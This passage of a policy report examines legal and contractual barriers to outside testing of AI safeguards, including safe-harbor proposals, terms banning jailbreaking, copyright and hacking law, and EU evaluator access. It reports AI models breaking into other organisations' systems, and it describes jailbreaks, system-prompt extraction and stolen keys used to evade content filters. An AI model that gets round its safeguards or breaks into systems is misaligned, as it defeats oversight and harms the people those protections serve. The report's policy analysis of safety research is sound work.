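3. If there is one, they check whether the researcher belongs to a recognised institution, whether the flagged requests fit the registered plan, and whether the researcher has broken the disclosure rules.
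4. If doubts remain, the company may suspend the account and contact the institution or the researcher's supervisor.
5. The researcher can appeal, ideally to an independent reviewer, and gets a decision within a fixed time such as 30 days.

This would work well for a doctoral student with a planned experiment. It would not have helped Southen, an artist who was following up on something he had just noticed, or Boucher, who found the flaw by accident. Journalists would also have trouble. The legal half of the proposal protects researchers based on their conduct, regardless of who they are, but this version of the technical half protects those with institutional backing.

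When testers register, the developer also learns which accounts are theirs. OpenAI already gives accounts that it rates as higher risk a more cautious version of Astra. If a developer gave registered testers a more cautious version too, even without intending to cheat, the testers would be measuring a product that ordinary customers don't use.

### Research as a cover for misuse

The main worry about a safe harbor is that people with bad intentions would call themselves researchers. Longpre and colleagues answer that the protection depends on obeying the law and the disclosure rules, and that compliance is judged after the fact. A person who extracts a recipe for poison and uses it, or sells the jailbreak, has no protection, and the developer can still enforce its policy against them. In a statement published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, a free-speech organisation at Columbia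 University, several of the paper's authors add that the existing rules deter honest researchers from investigating weaknesses that malicious users exploit anyway.

This reply seems right about lawsuits. A promise not to sue honest researchers doesn't help criminals, who can't meet its conditions and probably weren't worried about breach of contract.

The case for judging researchers after the fact is weaker for suspensions, because a later judgement can't take back an answer the model has already given. The proposed commitment doesn't require developers to switch off their filters, so someone posing as a researcher would face the same model as everybody else, but a protected account would give them more attempts. If a jailbreak works once in a hundred tries, closing the account after ten holds the chance of success to about 10%, and a protected account would lose that limit. Honest testers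 also need the extra tries, because they can't measure a failure rate without them. The technical safe harbor therefore has to rely on some check in advance, which burdens artists and journalists.

A recent case suggests that registration would catch some impostors. Tom's Guide's *Anthropic says it blocked researchers using Claude for possible bioweapon research* reports that Anthropic cut off scientists who had disguised their location and obscured the purpose of their work. The company did not know whether they meant any harm. Under the scheme in the appendix, it would have found no registration and could have closed the accounts as it did. It would be harder to catch a scientist at a respected institute who registers a plausible project but has another purpose, because the scheme would then depend on the institute noticing.

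Klyman and colleagues make a stronger claim than they need to when they tell policymakers that safety testing adds no safety risk because foreign adversaries will find the flaws anyway. Some adversaries will, but a leaked universal jailbreak also helps people who could never have found it themselves. The 2024 paper is more careful and concedes that others may weigh the risks differently and that the question needs more empirical work.

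### The open letter and the response

The researchers published their paper in March 2024 with an open letter signed by more than 350 researchers and advocates. In the letter, quoted in DailyAI's *Researchers join open letter advocating for independent AI evaluations* (2024), the signatories asked for the legal safe harbor and for independent reviewers to handle researchers' applications. The independent review was partly meant to address "the concern of companies selecting their own evaluators".

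Leading AI companies had already accepted the general principle in July 2023, when they promised the White House that they would encourage outsiders to find and report flaws. Klyman and two colleagues wrote in June 2024 that few had kept the promise. Some companies liked the idea of a safe harbor, but their lawyers were cautious, and several companies had indicated that they would not change anything until the government made them. Klyman and colleagues therefore called on Congress to extend a planned safe harbor for social-media research to generative AI, and to widen a Pentagon bug bounty from security flaws to unsafe behaviour. Stanford HAI's policy brief *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025), written by some of the paper's authors, was still making the case in February 2025.

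OpenAI changed its policy within weeks of privately receiving a draft, before the public letter, and this is the clearest effect of the campaign. Three months after the letter, its organisers were reporting resistance. Some developers have opened programmes for outside testers since the letter, so the signatures may have had some effect.

### The 2025 proposal for reporting flaws

A safe harbor lets researchers look for flaws, but they still need to know how to report the ones they find. In March 2025, a larger group of 34 authors addressed this problem in *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*. Longpre and Appel, who summarised the paper, say that people who find flaws often don't know what to report, when, or to whom, so they report nothing or tell only one of the companies affected.

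Their first remedy is a standard form. Boucher's discovery shows what it would ask for:

| Field | What the reporter enters | Boucher's finding as an example |
|---|---|---|
| System | The product and version | Midjourney, with its version number |
| Timestamps | When it happened | 31 January 2024, for The Debrief's test |
| Description | What went wrong | Nude images in answer to an innocuous request |
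| Reproduction | How to make it happen again | The exact wording and settings |
| Policy | Which rule the output breaks | The company's ban on nudity |
| Frequency | How often relevant requests produce the bad output | Not measured; The Debrief said only that it happened "easily" |
| Tags | Labels that help staff decide what to fix first | For instance, "sexual content" |

The form would fill in some fields automatically and leave others optional. The policy field may be the most useful in a dispute, because it holds the company to its own rule. The frequency field would have helped Boucher's case the most, because nobody had measured how often the filter failed.

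The 2025 paper also offers legal wording for developers to adopt. The 2024 version protects researchers who comply with the company's policy. Longpre and Appel describe the newer commitment as one in which the company refrains from legal action if there is no evidence that the researcher broke its rules, which favours the researcher when the facts are unclear.

They propose "flaw bounties". Developers that include AI in their bug bounties often pay only for security flaws. Flaw bounties would also cover safety and trustworthiness, so someone could earn a reward for showing that a chatbot gives dangerous medical advice. They also want a proper reporting channel to replace the usual company email address. Reporters should be able to stay anonymous while they help the developer reproduce the flaw and follow the repair. This is hard to reconcile with the 2024 scheme, in which researchers register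 their names to keep their accounts. Anonymity is most useful to people like Boucher, whom registration would not have protected.

The last piece is a Disclosure Coordination Center, modelled on those in software security. It would pass a single report to everyone who needs to act, including suppliers of training data and developers of other systems with the same flaw. A researcher can't easily do this alone, because companies build AI models into products without telling the public whose models they use. But when several companies share a flaw that none has fixed, each extra recipient makes a leak more likely, so the centre would have to judge whom to tell and when. FLARE-AI, the 2026 design for a single form that reaches several developers, builds on the same idea.

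### The terms in 2026

Since the letter, it has become easier to describe what companies permit, but not necessarily easier to get permission. *Regulatory gray areas of LLM Terms* (Davidson, Burnat and colleagues, 2026) compared the terms that Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, OpenAI and xAI had in force in November 2025, and found large differences in how strict and specific they were. Anyone who wants to run the same test on all five companies' chatbots therefore has to comply with five different sets of terms.

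X, the social network that offers the chatbot Grok to its users, introduced new terms on 15 January 2026. The technology site PiunikaWeb reports that the terms explicitly banned "jailbreaking", "prompt engineering" and "prompt injection" intended to override safety controls, and that violators could lose their accounts. A well-known jailbreaker who goes by Pliny the Liberator spotted the wording, but most users would not have known about it, because *Updates to our Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025), X's own summary of the changes, mentions only "additional prohibitions against interfering with the services". The penalty is unusually awkward for testers, who may need the same X account to publish their findings.

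X reissued its terms on 9 October 2026, according to ConductAtlas' *X Terms of Service*. Grok's developer, the former xAI, has a separate policy that took effect in August, in which it calls itself SpaceXSI (2026). The policy bans jailbreaking and "adversarial prompting" except by members of an official red team or people with the company's written consent. Written consent is at least something a researcher can show in a dispute, whereas an xAI policy from before the name change asked for the company's "official blessing".

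OpenRouter sells access to many developers' models through a single account, which makes it well suited to comparing safeguards. According to OpenRouter's *Red Teaming*, most developers' terms don't support such testing, so customers must get approval first. They submit the purpose of the research, the models, the general techniques and a timeline. Approval usually takes five business days and is at OpenRouter's discretion. Customers who test even one model without approval risk a ban from the platform, which would end their access to all the models.

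OpenRouter asks for much the same information as the registration form in the 2024 paper, and five days is quick. However, Longpre and colleagues wanted independent reviewers and an appeal, whereas OpenRouter, SpaceXSI and Anthropic each make the decision themselves. A researcher who obeys all three companies' rules tests only what they have agreed to, and so loses part of the independence that makes outside testing valuable. Some will test without asking, as many did in 2024, and hope that nobody enforces the rule.

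### Eleven million bans

Developers enforce their rules on a large scale. Anthropic reports in *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) that it banned 11.4 million accounts between January and June 2026, or about 63,000 a day. It received 398,000 appeals, equal to 3.5% of bans, and overturned 42,000 bans, so roughly one appeal in ten succeeded.

These figures are an improvement on 2024, when Longpre and colleagues found no appeals process at Anthropic, but they are a poor guide to how often the company bans users wrongly. The 42,000 reversals are 0.4% of all bans, but most banned users never appealed, whether because they had broken the rules, had another account or didn't think an appeal was worth the trouble.

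Anthropic doesn't break down its bans by reason or type of user, so nobody can tell from the figures how many of the banned users were researchers. The total also includes people who broke its rules on where Claude is available. The number of researchers could be negligible, but if one ban in 100,000 had hit a researcher, that would make 114 in six months, far more than the handful of cases described publicly. Anthropic could narrow the range by asking people who appeal whether they were doing research and publishing the count.

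## Laws that can make testing illegal: copyright, hacking and child abuse imagery

A researcher who breaks a developer's terms of service usually risks only losing their account, but one whose test also breaks a statute can be sued for damages or imprisoned. Researchers in the United States have worried mainly about two laws that predate chatbots, one on copy protection and one on hacking, and it was long unclear how either applies to a jailbreak. The laws against child abuse imagery are much clearer and leave researchers almost no legal way to test whether a model will produce it.

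### Copyright law and digital locks

Congress passed section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act in 1998 to stop people from breaking the digital locks on films, music and software. It forbids anyone to "circumvent a technological measure" that controls access to a copyrighted work. A measure controls access if people ordinarily need the owner's authority to get past it, for example by entering a password. Circumventing it means decrypting, bypassing, removing or disabling it without that authority. A person can break this law without infringing the copyright in the work.

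Section 1201 would apply to a safeguard test if a court treated the chatbot's software as the protected work and its safeguards as the locks on that work. A copyright owner can claim $200 to $2,500 for each act of circumvention. Showing that a fix has halved a 10% failure rate takes about 860 tries. If a court counted each try separately, the researcher would owe between $172,000 and $2.15 million.

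Every three years the Librarian of Congress can exempt particular uses from section 1201's ban on circumvention, on the advice of the Register of Copyrights, who runs the US Copyright Office. Petitioners have to show that the ban is hurting lawful uses, or probably will within three years.

In 2023 Jonathan Weiss petitioned for an exemption to bypass access controls on generative AI models "solely for the purpose of researching biases". Others soon asked for a broader exemption covering "trustworthiness" research, meaning tests for harmful output in general, such as discrimination, sexual imagery or copyright infringement. Those asking included HackerOne, which runs bug bounties for other companies; the Hacking Policy Council, which lobbies for legal protection of security research; and a group of academics led by Klyman. Section 1201 already had an exemption for good-faith security research,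 but a study of racial bias might not count as security research.

The U.S. Copyright Office's *Section 1201 Rulemaking* (2024) sets out the arguments on both sides. Supporters said researchers have to get past account requirements, limits on how fast a user can send requests, and the safeguards themselves. They argued that the research was fair use, a lawful use of copyrighted material that needs no permission, because it produces information about a program and does not replace it. They also said researchers feared legal action as well as losing their accounts.

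The objections came from ACT, a trade group for app makers; the bodies that license copy protection for DVDs and Blu-ray discs; and a coalition called Joint Creators II. No leading AI developer filed an opposition of its own. The disc licensors pointed out that manufacturers were building AI into televisions and disc players, so a loosely worded exemption might let people break the locks on films. Opponents also said that nobody had identified a lock on a generative model. They argued that the researchers' obstacle was a contract and that the Copyright Office has no power over contracts.

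### The refusal

The Register recommended refusing the exemption in October 2024, and the Librarian agreed. The Register accepted that the research was valuable and probably fair use. But she narrowed the request to online services such as ChatGPT and Midjourney, which the evidence was about, and found that section 1201 was not what held the researchers back.

The Register's first reason was that a company that runs a model on its own servers can close an account whether or not section 1201 applies. In support, she quoted the 2024 safe-harbor paper, several of whose authors were asking for the exemption: "Legal safe harbors still do not prevent account suspensions".

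She also doubted that the researchers were circumventing anything. A password system does control access, and hacking into one could violate section 1201. But the researchers described opening new accounts and signing in normally, and most federal trial courts to consider the question have held that using valid credentials is not circumvention, even without permission. Rate limits only require the user to wait, not to enter anything, and OpenAI's documentation explains how to space out requests to stay within them.

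The Register's view of safeguards matters most for jailbreaking. A lock keeps people out until they supply the right thing, but a chatbot answers a "near infinite variety" of prompts without any special key, and the software processes a jailbreak like any other prompt. A jailbreak may defeat the purpose of the safeguard, but the Register saw no sign that it disables the safeguard as a technical measure. One study in the record found that OpenAI's filters missed 60% of phishing-related content even without an attack, which also makes them unlike a lock. She thought that attacks using seemingly random text came closest to traditional lock-breaking, but that even these might do no more than clever wording does.

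Oddly, this reasoning means that copyright law protects a safeguard less the more often it fails. The answer could also depend on the safeguard's design. A login system that keeps ordinary customers out of a less guarded model, such as Anthropic's Mythos 5, is a lock in the ordinary sense. A researcher who broke into that system would be in a much weaker legal position than one who jailbreaks the public model.

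There was also little evidence of harm. In one study of jailbreaks, researchers left Ernie, a chatbot from the Chinese company Baidu, out of their main experiment partly because repeated attempts led to account suspensions, but they did not say that fear of section 1201 had stopped them. Southen opened two more Midjourney accounts after his ban and finished his project, and the record contained no evidence that Midjourney had threatened him with a section 1201 claim. The Register wanted some objective reason to fear a lawsuit, though she did not require examples of threatened ones.

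This standard is hard to meet, since researchers who give up on a project rarely document it. It was still reasonable here, because the supporters needed to separate fear of this law from fear of losing an account, and they had mostly described the two together.

The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), the part of the Commerce Department that the Register must consult, disagreed with her and supported an exemption. By the U.S. Copyright Office's account, NTIA shared her view of new accounts and speed limits but not of all jailbreaks. Many chatbots run on a "system prompt", hidden instructions that the developer places ahead of the user's words. NTIA argued that if the developer has trained the model to keep those instructions secret, a jailbreak that extracts them circumvents a lock. This argument is stronger than the general case for exempting jailbreaks, because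 the researcher reads text that the developer had withheld, whereas a tester who only checks whether the model will write a bomb recipe does not.

The Register also had reservations about exempting tests on other people's servers without their permission. Past exemptions mostly concerned copies and devices that users had acquired lawfully. Running a large model costs money, and heavy testing might make it harder for companies to offer free or cheap access.

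### What the refusal is worth to a tester

Some supporters of the exemption were pleased with the refusal. Harley Geiger, who argued the Hacking Policy Council's case at the hearing, later co-wrote the Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law's *A Partial Win for AI Red Teaming from the Copyright Office*. The paper notes that the council had asked the Office to confirm that common testing methods do not violate section 1201. A researcher who receives a legal threat can now cite the Office's reasoning.

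This is better in one respect than an exemption, which would have lasted three years and covered only those who met its conditions. The Register worried that granting an exemption would imply that anyone it didn't cover was breaking the law. But the Office's opinion does not bind the courts, which decide what section 1201 means. The Register also limited her conclusions to the conduct "described in the record". Someone who breaks encryption to study a model for bias is still at risk, according to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law.

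The Copyright Office's general counsel, Suzy Wilson, told reporters that the decision was "not a statement by us regarding the underlying policy", as quoted in IPWatchdog's *Copyright Office Denies Proposed AI Security Research Exemption*. Wilson suggested that Congress or another agency might want to act.

The next round is under way. Petitions were due in August 2026, and on 28 October the U.S. Copyright Office published a notice that sorts the requests for new or wider exemptions into ten classes. The Office's overview of the round, *Tenth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding, 2027 Cycle* (2026), names only the class on repair, so it does not show whether any class covers AI research. Supporters of each class must submit evidence by 7 December 2026, and opponents have until 22 February 2027. New exemptions would run from October 2027 to October 2030.

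The Register intends to recommend renewing every current exemption except one for repairing medical devices, so the security research exemption should be renewed. That exemption requires either a lawfully acquired device or permission from whoever runs the computer, and an outsider testing a chatbot on the developer's servers usually has neither. If researchers seek an AI exemption in this round or a later one, their most useful evidence would be a specific project that someone dropped because a lawyer advised that it might violate section 1201.

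### Hacking law after *Van Buren*

Klyman and colleagues warned in June 2024, while their request was pending, that a copyright exemption would not be enough, because researchers could still be liable under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking. The 1986 act forbids people to access a computer without authorization, or to "exceed authorized access" and obtain information they are not entitled to. Prosecutors can bring charges, and a company can sue if the intrusion costs it at least $5,000 in a year.

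For years, prosecutors and some companies argued that people exceed their authorized access when they use a computer for a purpose its owner has forbidden. Under that reading, almost any jailbreak could be a federal crime, because the terms of service forbid it.

The Supreme Court rejected this reading in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021). Nathan Van Buren, a Georgia police sergeant, had searched a police database for a licence plate in return for money. His department allowed him to use the database, but only for police work. The court held by six to three that he had not broken the hacking law, whatever his motive, because he was entitled to use that part of the system. It compared access to a gate that is either up or down. The majority also objected that the government's reading would criminalise "a breathtaking amount of commonplace computer activity".

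The gate seems to be up for someone who jailbreaks a chatbot from a valid account. The developer has let this customer send prompts and receive answers, and the jailbreak changes what the model writes without opening another part of the computer. A researcher who uses prompts to extract another customer's files would have a much weaker defence, because those files were never open to them. The court said in a footnote that it was not deciding whether only technical barriers can close the gate or whether a contract or policy can too, so a developer could still argue that its ban on jailbreaking closes it.

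A researcher whose account has been suspended faces more legal risk than one whose account is still open. In *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), a company had kept collecting data from Facebook, with users' consent, after Facebook sent it a letter telling it to stop and blocked its internet address. A federal appeals court in California held that breaking the terms of use did not by itself violate the hacking law, but that continuing after Facebook had expressly withdrawn permission did. So Southen's decision to open new accounts after a ban, which the Copyright Office considered outside section 1201, might still violate the hacking law. An automatic suspension is less explicit than a lawyer's letter, and the decision predates *Van Buren*, but a cautious researcher who had received such a letter would stop.

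### The Justice Department's promise

In May 2022 the Justice Department told federal prosecutors not to charge people under the hacking law for good-faith security research. The policy covers testing, investigating or correcting a "security flaw or vulnerability". The work must be designed to avoid harm, and the tester must use the results mainly to make that kind of system safer. A person who finds a flaw in order to extort the system's owner does not qualify, even if they call it research.

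The promise has three gaps for people who test AI safeguards. It covers only criminal charges, so a developer can still sue. State prosecutors enforce their own hacking laws and do not have to follow it. It also applies to security research, a term that more clearly includes testing whether a chatbot leaks customers' passwords than testing whether it gives racist advice about tenants. Ilona Cohen, HackerOne's chief legal and policy officer, said that the policy's wording "doesn't necessarily apply to all AI research", according to CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research*.

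The Justice Department took its definition of good-faith research from the Copyright Office's exemption for security research, so the meaning of "security" matters under both copyright and hacking law. In 2024 NTIA asked the Register to read that exemption broadly if she refused the new one, so that biased or infringing output could itself count as a security flaw. The Register declined, partly because nobody had formally asked to expand the existing exemption. The broader reading would not have bound prosecutors, but it would have given researchers a good argument that the department's policy protects them too.

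After the refusal, the Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law reported that the Justice Department was exploring protections for people who disclose AI flaws. HackerOne had pushed the department to say how its policy applied to AI. By 2026, the department had given no further guidance, and HackerOne had drawn up a voluntary promise for companies to adopt instead.

### Microsoft's suit over its guardrails

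Microsoft has used these laws against people who got around its AI safeguards, though they were not researchers. In December 2024 it sued ten unnamed people in a federal court in Virginia. It accused them of stealing customers' keys to its Azure OpenAI Service, which gives businesses access to OpenAI's models, and of building software that used the keys and evaded the content filters. Microsoft said they then sold access to others, who made harmful images, including fake intimate pictures of celebrities. In February 2025 it named four defendants, living in Iran, Britain, Hong Kong and Vietnam.

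Only two months after the Copyright Office published its view of jailbreaks, the claims included both hacking and violations of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act. The copyright claim was open to challenge because most of the trial courts the Office cited had held that misusing a valid password is not circumvention, and an access key works much like a password. The hacking claim was simpler. Someone who uses a stolen key has no permission to be in the system at all, so the defendants could get little help from *Van Buren*.

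The case is a poor guide to how a court would treat an outside researcher who has a paid account and hasn't stolen or sold anything. But it does show that a large developer is willing to describe getting past its filters as part of a legal wrong. A researcher who shares an access key with colleagues, or borrows one after a ban, would be at greater legal risk than one who uses their own.

### Child abuse imagery

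People who test image generators have good reason to check whether the programs will make sexual images of children. In the copyright proceeding, the Hacking Policy Council gave the production of synthetic child abuse material as an example of behaviour that researchers might need to test for, but no copyright exemption could have made that test legal.

US federal law prohibits producing, possessing or distributing child sexual abuse material. The definition includes computer-generated images that an ordinary viewer could not tell from photographs of a real child, and sexual images to which a real child's face has been added. A separate obscenity law covers some drawings and other images that show no real child. Neither law has an exception for safety research. A tester who gets past a model's safeguard against such images therefore produces illegal material as evidence of the flaw, and even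 a failed attempt may be a crime.

People charged with possession have a narrow defence if they had fewer than three images and promptly destroyed them or reported them to the police. This suits someone who comes across an image by accident, but a researcher measuring how often a filter fails would need many more than two. The defence does not apply to a charge of producing images.

The US Constitution places some limits on laws against computer-generated child abuse imagery. In 2002 the Supreme Court struck down a broad ban on computer-generated images that involved no real child, and Congress responded with narrower laws. In February 2025 a federal judge in Wisconsin dismissed a charge against a man for possessing obscene AI-generated images in his own home, but let the charge of producing them stand. The dismissal doesn't help a tester, who has to produce an image to show that the safeguard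 failed.

A developer's safe harbor can't solve this problem, because the state decides whether to prosecute. American law also requires online services to report apparent child abuse material that they become aware of, so a developer might have to report a researcher it had invited to test the product. The developer's own staff have no general exemption either, so a company that obeys the law may not know how well its safeguard works.

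Testers can use lawful substitutes, such as checking whether an image generator refuses to make sexual pictures of adults without their consent. Failing this test is cause for concern, but a model that passes could still make sexual images of children. The law also restricts research on images that a product has already published. When Grok users spread sexualised images on X in early 2026, researchers who wanted to count those that showed children had to avoid collecting illegal material.

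### Britain's authorised testers

Britain's Protection of Children Act 1978 similarly makes it an offence to make an indecent photograph of a child, or a "pseudo-photograph" that looks like one, and courts have treated downloading an image as making one. People working on criminal investigations have a defence, but it was not written for routine checks on an AI product before anyone has used it to commit a crime.

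In November 2025 the British government announced an amendment to its Crime and Policing Bill that would let ministers authorise testers. The government said these could include AI developers and child-protection organisations such as the Internet Watch Foundation, a charity that finds child abuse images online and gets them removed. An authorised tester could check whether a model can produce such images without committing an offence, under conditions meant to keep the work secure. The change would also cover tests for extreme pornography and for intimate images made without the subject's consent.

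The scheme leaves the decision to the government, the only party that can lift a criminal ban. Parliament first has to grant the power, and ministers then have to set the conditions and name the testers. An organisation without a designation remains exposed to prosecution even after the legislation passes, so anyone planning such a test has reason to check that they are designated before starting.

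Designation also limits who can do the testing. A charity with secure rooms and trained staff is an obvious candidate, and there are strong reasons to keep amateurs away from this material. But the bill does not give university researchers or journalists a right to test, and a developer authorised to test its own model is still checking itself. The scheme will provide an outside check only if ministers also authorise organisations that the developers don't control, and let them publish how often a named product fails, which they could do without showing anyone an image.

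A US Senate bill, the PROACTIV AI Data Act, would have a federal standards agency write guidance on screening training data for child abuse images, and would limit the legal liability of developers that follow it. Senators John Cornyn and Andy Kim introduced the bill in 2025. Cleaner training data should make models less likely to produce such images. But the bill would protect developers who search their own data, whereas the British scheme would protect people who test what a finished model can produce.

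### The new state AI laws

Several American states have begun to regulate advanced AI directly, but so far they have not protected outside testers. Disclose.io, a project that promotes legal protection for security researchers, reviewed ten bills from seven states in *What Ten State AI Bills Mean for Security Research* (2026). Four had become law by August 2026, in California, Illinois, New York and Connecticut. The bills impose requirements on large developers, such as publishing a safety framework, assessing catastrophic risks and reporting incidents, and some also require audits. None of the bills makes researchers liable, but none contains a safe harbor for good-faith security research that uses an advanced model.

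The review is mainly about people who use a chatbot as a tool, for instance to look for weaknesses in a client's network, and only indirectly about people who test the chatbot itself. It warns that a developer with a legal duty to reduce the risk of cyberattacks has one more reason to refuse a request that might be innocent. A Michigan bill, for example, would require developers to plan for "a cyberattack conducted by or assisted by a foundation model", without distinguishing a criminal from a professional hired by the network's owner.

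These laws are written for disasters. Michigan's bill applies to events with more than 100 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, and California's law and those modelled on it use a threshold of 50 people or the same sum. Ordinary security work does not cause harm on that scale. Disclose.io argues that developers will nevertheless restrict any capability that could in theory contribute to such a disaster. It labels this an inference, and acknowledges that AI companies were refusing requests for cyberattacks before anyone drafted the bills. The effect on people who test safeguards would be similar, because they type the requests that a developer most wants to block. They could still legitimately measure a stricter filter, but stricter account bans would make it harder to measure anything.

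California's law protects some developer employees who report a danger, but not outsiders who find the same danger.

Connecticut comes closest to recognising legitimate testing. Its law defines a cyberattack as access to a computer or network "without authorization or in a manner that exceeds granted authorization" that damages the integrity or availability of data or a system. If a hospital hires someone to break into its network and that person uses Claude, the work is not a cyberattack under this definition. Disclose.io recommends the wording to other states, but notes that a definition is weaker than a safe harbor. The developer does not have to plan for authorised tests as a risk, but it can still treat them as misuse and close the tester's account.

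The definition helps less when the target is the chatbot itself, because the hospital can authorise an attack on its own network but only the developer can authorise one on its model. A jailbreak that only produces a forbidden answer probably isn't a cyberattack under Connecticut law anyway, since it damages no data and leaves the service running. The researcher can still lose their account for it.

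## European rules that require access for outside researchers

American law mostly lets developers decide who may test their models, but the European Union requires some access in two ways. A code of practice under the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, commits developers to letting evaluators test their models. The Digital Services Act (DSA), a 2022 law on online services, lets researchers demand data from the largest platforms and search engines.

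### What the Code promises evaluators

Independent experts wrote the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, published in July 2025. Its safety and security chapter is for the few developers whose models are advanced enough to pose "systemic risks". Every developer that signs must examine four such risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; large-scale cyberattacks; loss of human control over a model; and manipulation of large populations or powerful decision-makers.

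After release, signatories have to give "an adequate number of independent external evaluators" what the chapter calls "adequate free access" to:

- the most capable version of the model on the market, as far as the risk in question is concerned;
- its chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before answering, if available;
- the matching version with the fewest safeguards, such as one trained to help with everything, if it exists.

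Ordinary customers get only the version of a model with safeguards. Access to the unguarded version helps an evaluator interpret failed attacks. If a jailbroken model gives a useless weapon recipe, the evaluator can use the unguarded version to check whether a safeguard made the answer worse or the model could not produce a better one.

"Free" presumably means free of charge, which helps anyone who needs hundreds of tries. The glossary defines "appropriate" but not "adequate", so a signatory could argue that two evaluators are enough. Signatories also protect retests by agreeing not to train their models on the evaluators' prompts, or on the answers, without permission.

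The chapter also forbids "legal or technical retaliation" against evaluators for testing or for publishing what they find. This is close to what the 2024 safe-harbor proposal asked for, and in some respects stronger:

| | 2024 proposal | 2025 Code |
|---|---|---|
| Who is protected | Anyone doing good-faith research within the rules | Independent external evaluators |
| Subject of the tests | Anything the usage policy forbids | Systemic risks |
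| Account suspensions | "All reasonable efforts" to avoid them | No technical retaliation |
| Wait before publication | Usually 90 days | At most 30 business days (about six weeks), with exceptions |

Evaluators lose the protection if they deliberately disrupt the service, misuse other people's data or endanger the public. They also lose it if they use their findings as threats or ignore the company's disclosure procedure.

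That procedure can delay publication beyond 30 business days only if this is "exceptionally necessary", for instance because disclosure would materially increase the risk. A company could say that about almost any universal jailbreak for weapons, and the chapter doesn't name anyone else to decide. Still, a permanent ban on publishing seems to conflict with these terms. Anthropic signed the Code, but the rules of its closed bounty let it block publication indefinitely. It could argue that people it pays for jailbreaks are not "independent external evaluators" in the Code's sense.

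### How independent the evaluators are

The glossary defines an independent external evaluator as one that has "no financial, operational, or management dependence" on the developer and reaches its conclusions free of the developer's control. But the developer selects the evaluators. It has to publish its criteria for assessing applications, which makes favouritism easier to spot. It doesn't have to use an independent reviewer or hear appeals, both of which Longpre and colleagues had wanted. In practice these evaluators may be closer to contractors than to outside researchers.

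It is also unclear whether the ban on retaliation covers a researcher who never applied. The ban refers to "the independent external evaluators", which most naturally means evaluators the developer has admitted, although the definition doesn't mention selection. A cautious researcher would assume that tests run from an ordinary account are unprotected.

The subject matter is also narrow. Southen's copyright tests and Boucher's discovery of unwanted nudity fall outside the four named risks. Signatories must consider other dangers, including intimate images made without consent, when they draw up their own lists of risks, but they decide which ones to add.

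The Code also requires outside evaluation before release, and suggests allowing at least 20 business days for most tests. A developer can skip this evaluation if it searched early for qualified evaluators and found none. It can also skip the evaluation for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier one, and this exemption also removes the duty to provide access after release. To qualify, the new model must not score noticeably higher than the old one on relevant benchmarks, so a developer's most capable new models shouldn't be exempt.

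Developers have good reasons to be careful about who gets access. An unguarded model could do serious damage if a careless evaluator let it leak, and rivals could train their own models on its raw reasoning. While experts were drafting the Code, ACT (2024), the app makers' trade group, asked for more clarity on how access would fit with protecting intellectual property.

The final text addresses many of these concerns. Signatories can set stricter conditions for access to the version without safeguards and keep it on their own premises or hardware. Evaluators who work on a model before release need security protocols and must agree to protect any commercial secrets they see. These conditions make sense for weapons research, but they favour established organisations over individual researchers.

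### Who signed

The European Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 companies that signed the whole Code, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and the French developer Mistral AI. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, which contains the terms on evaluators. Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba are not on the list, and neither is Midjourney, which banned both Southen and Boucher.

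Signing the Code is voluntary. A company that signs can show that it complies with the AI Act by following the Code, which reduces its paperwork and gives it more legal certainty. Meta, which did not sign, still has to obey the Act, which requires developers of the most powerful models to assess and reduce the risks, but it can show compliance in other ways. The specific terms on free access and retaliation come from the Code. If a signatory broke them, an evaluator would have no obvious way to enforce them directly and would depend on the AI Office, the Commission body that supervises these developers.

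### The AI Office's first months of enforcement

Developers' duties under the Act began on 2 August 2025, but the AI Office could not enforce them until August 2026. For models already on the market when the duties began, it cannot enforce them until August 2027, according to the European Office of Cyprus' *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available*. Fable 5 and Astra are both recent enough for the 2026 date to apply.

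The Office can now demand information, evaluate a model itself and restrict its sale. It can also fine a developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The evaluation unit has only 36 people, according to Stan's *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026). By October, the Commission was facing criticism over the pace and resourcing of enforcement (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*).

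The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, with extra questions for developers of systemic-risk models, as Mätzler describes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Boursorama's *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations* (2026) reports that the requests went to dozens of companies. The Office also opened a complaint tool, which researchers could try if a signatory refused them access or closed their accounts.

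The EU AI Office sent requests to OpenAI and Anthropic after their models broke into other organisations' systems that summer. It had found the documents that the two companies volunteered insufficient. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology, said the questions covered "security, external evaluation and monitoring how models are used", according to a Euronews report relayed in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) reported that legal experts question how far the Office's powers reach in such cases.

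The Office has at least asked companies about external evaluation, but their answers aren't public. As of early December 2026, the only known enforcement consists of questions, which don't show whether any evaluator has received the access that the Code describes.

### How a researcher gets data under Article 40

Article 40 of the DSA takes the choice of researcher away from the company. It applies to "very large" online platforms and search engines, those with at least 45 million average monthly users in the EU, and it lets vetted researchers ask for internal data that the public can't see. The process has five steps:

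1. The researcher applies through an online portal to a Digital Services Coordinator, the national regulator for the DSA. The application can start in the researcher's own country, but the coordinator where the company has its EU base makes the decision.
2. The applicant shows affiliation with a research organisation, independence from commercial interests and an ability to keep the data secure. They also disclose who funds the project and commit to publishing the results, according to the European Commission's *Commission adopts delegated act on data access under the Digital Services Act*.
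3. The coordinator checks that the project needs the data to study systemic risks in the EU, or how well the company reduces them. If so, it vets the researcher for that project and sends the company a formal request.
4. The company has 15 days to ask for changes. It may object that it doesn't have the data, or that handing it over would seriously endanger its security or confidential information such as trade secrets. It must then suggest an alternative.
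5. The coordinator rules on the objection, and the company provides the data. The rules also allow for mediation.

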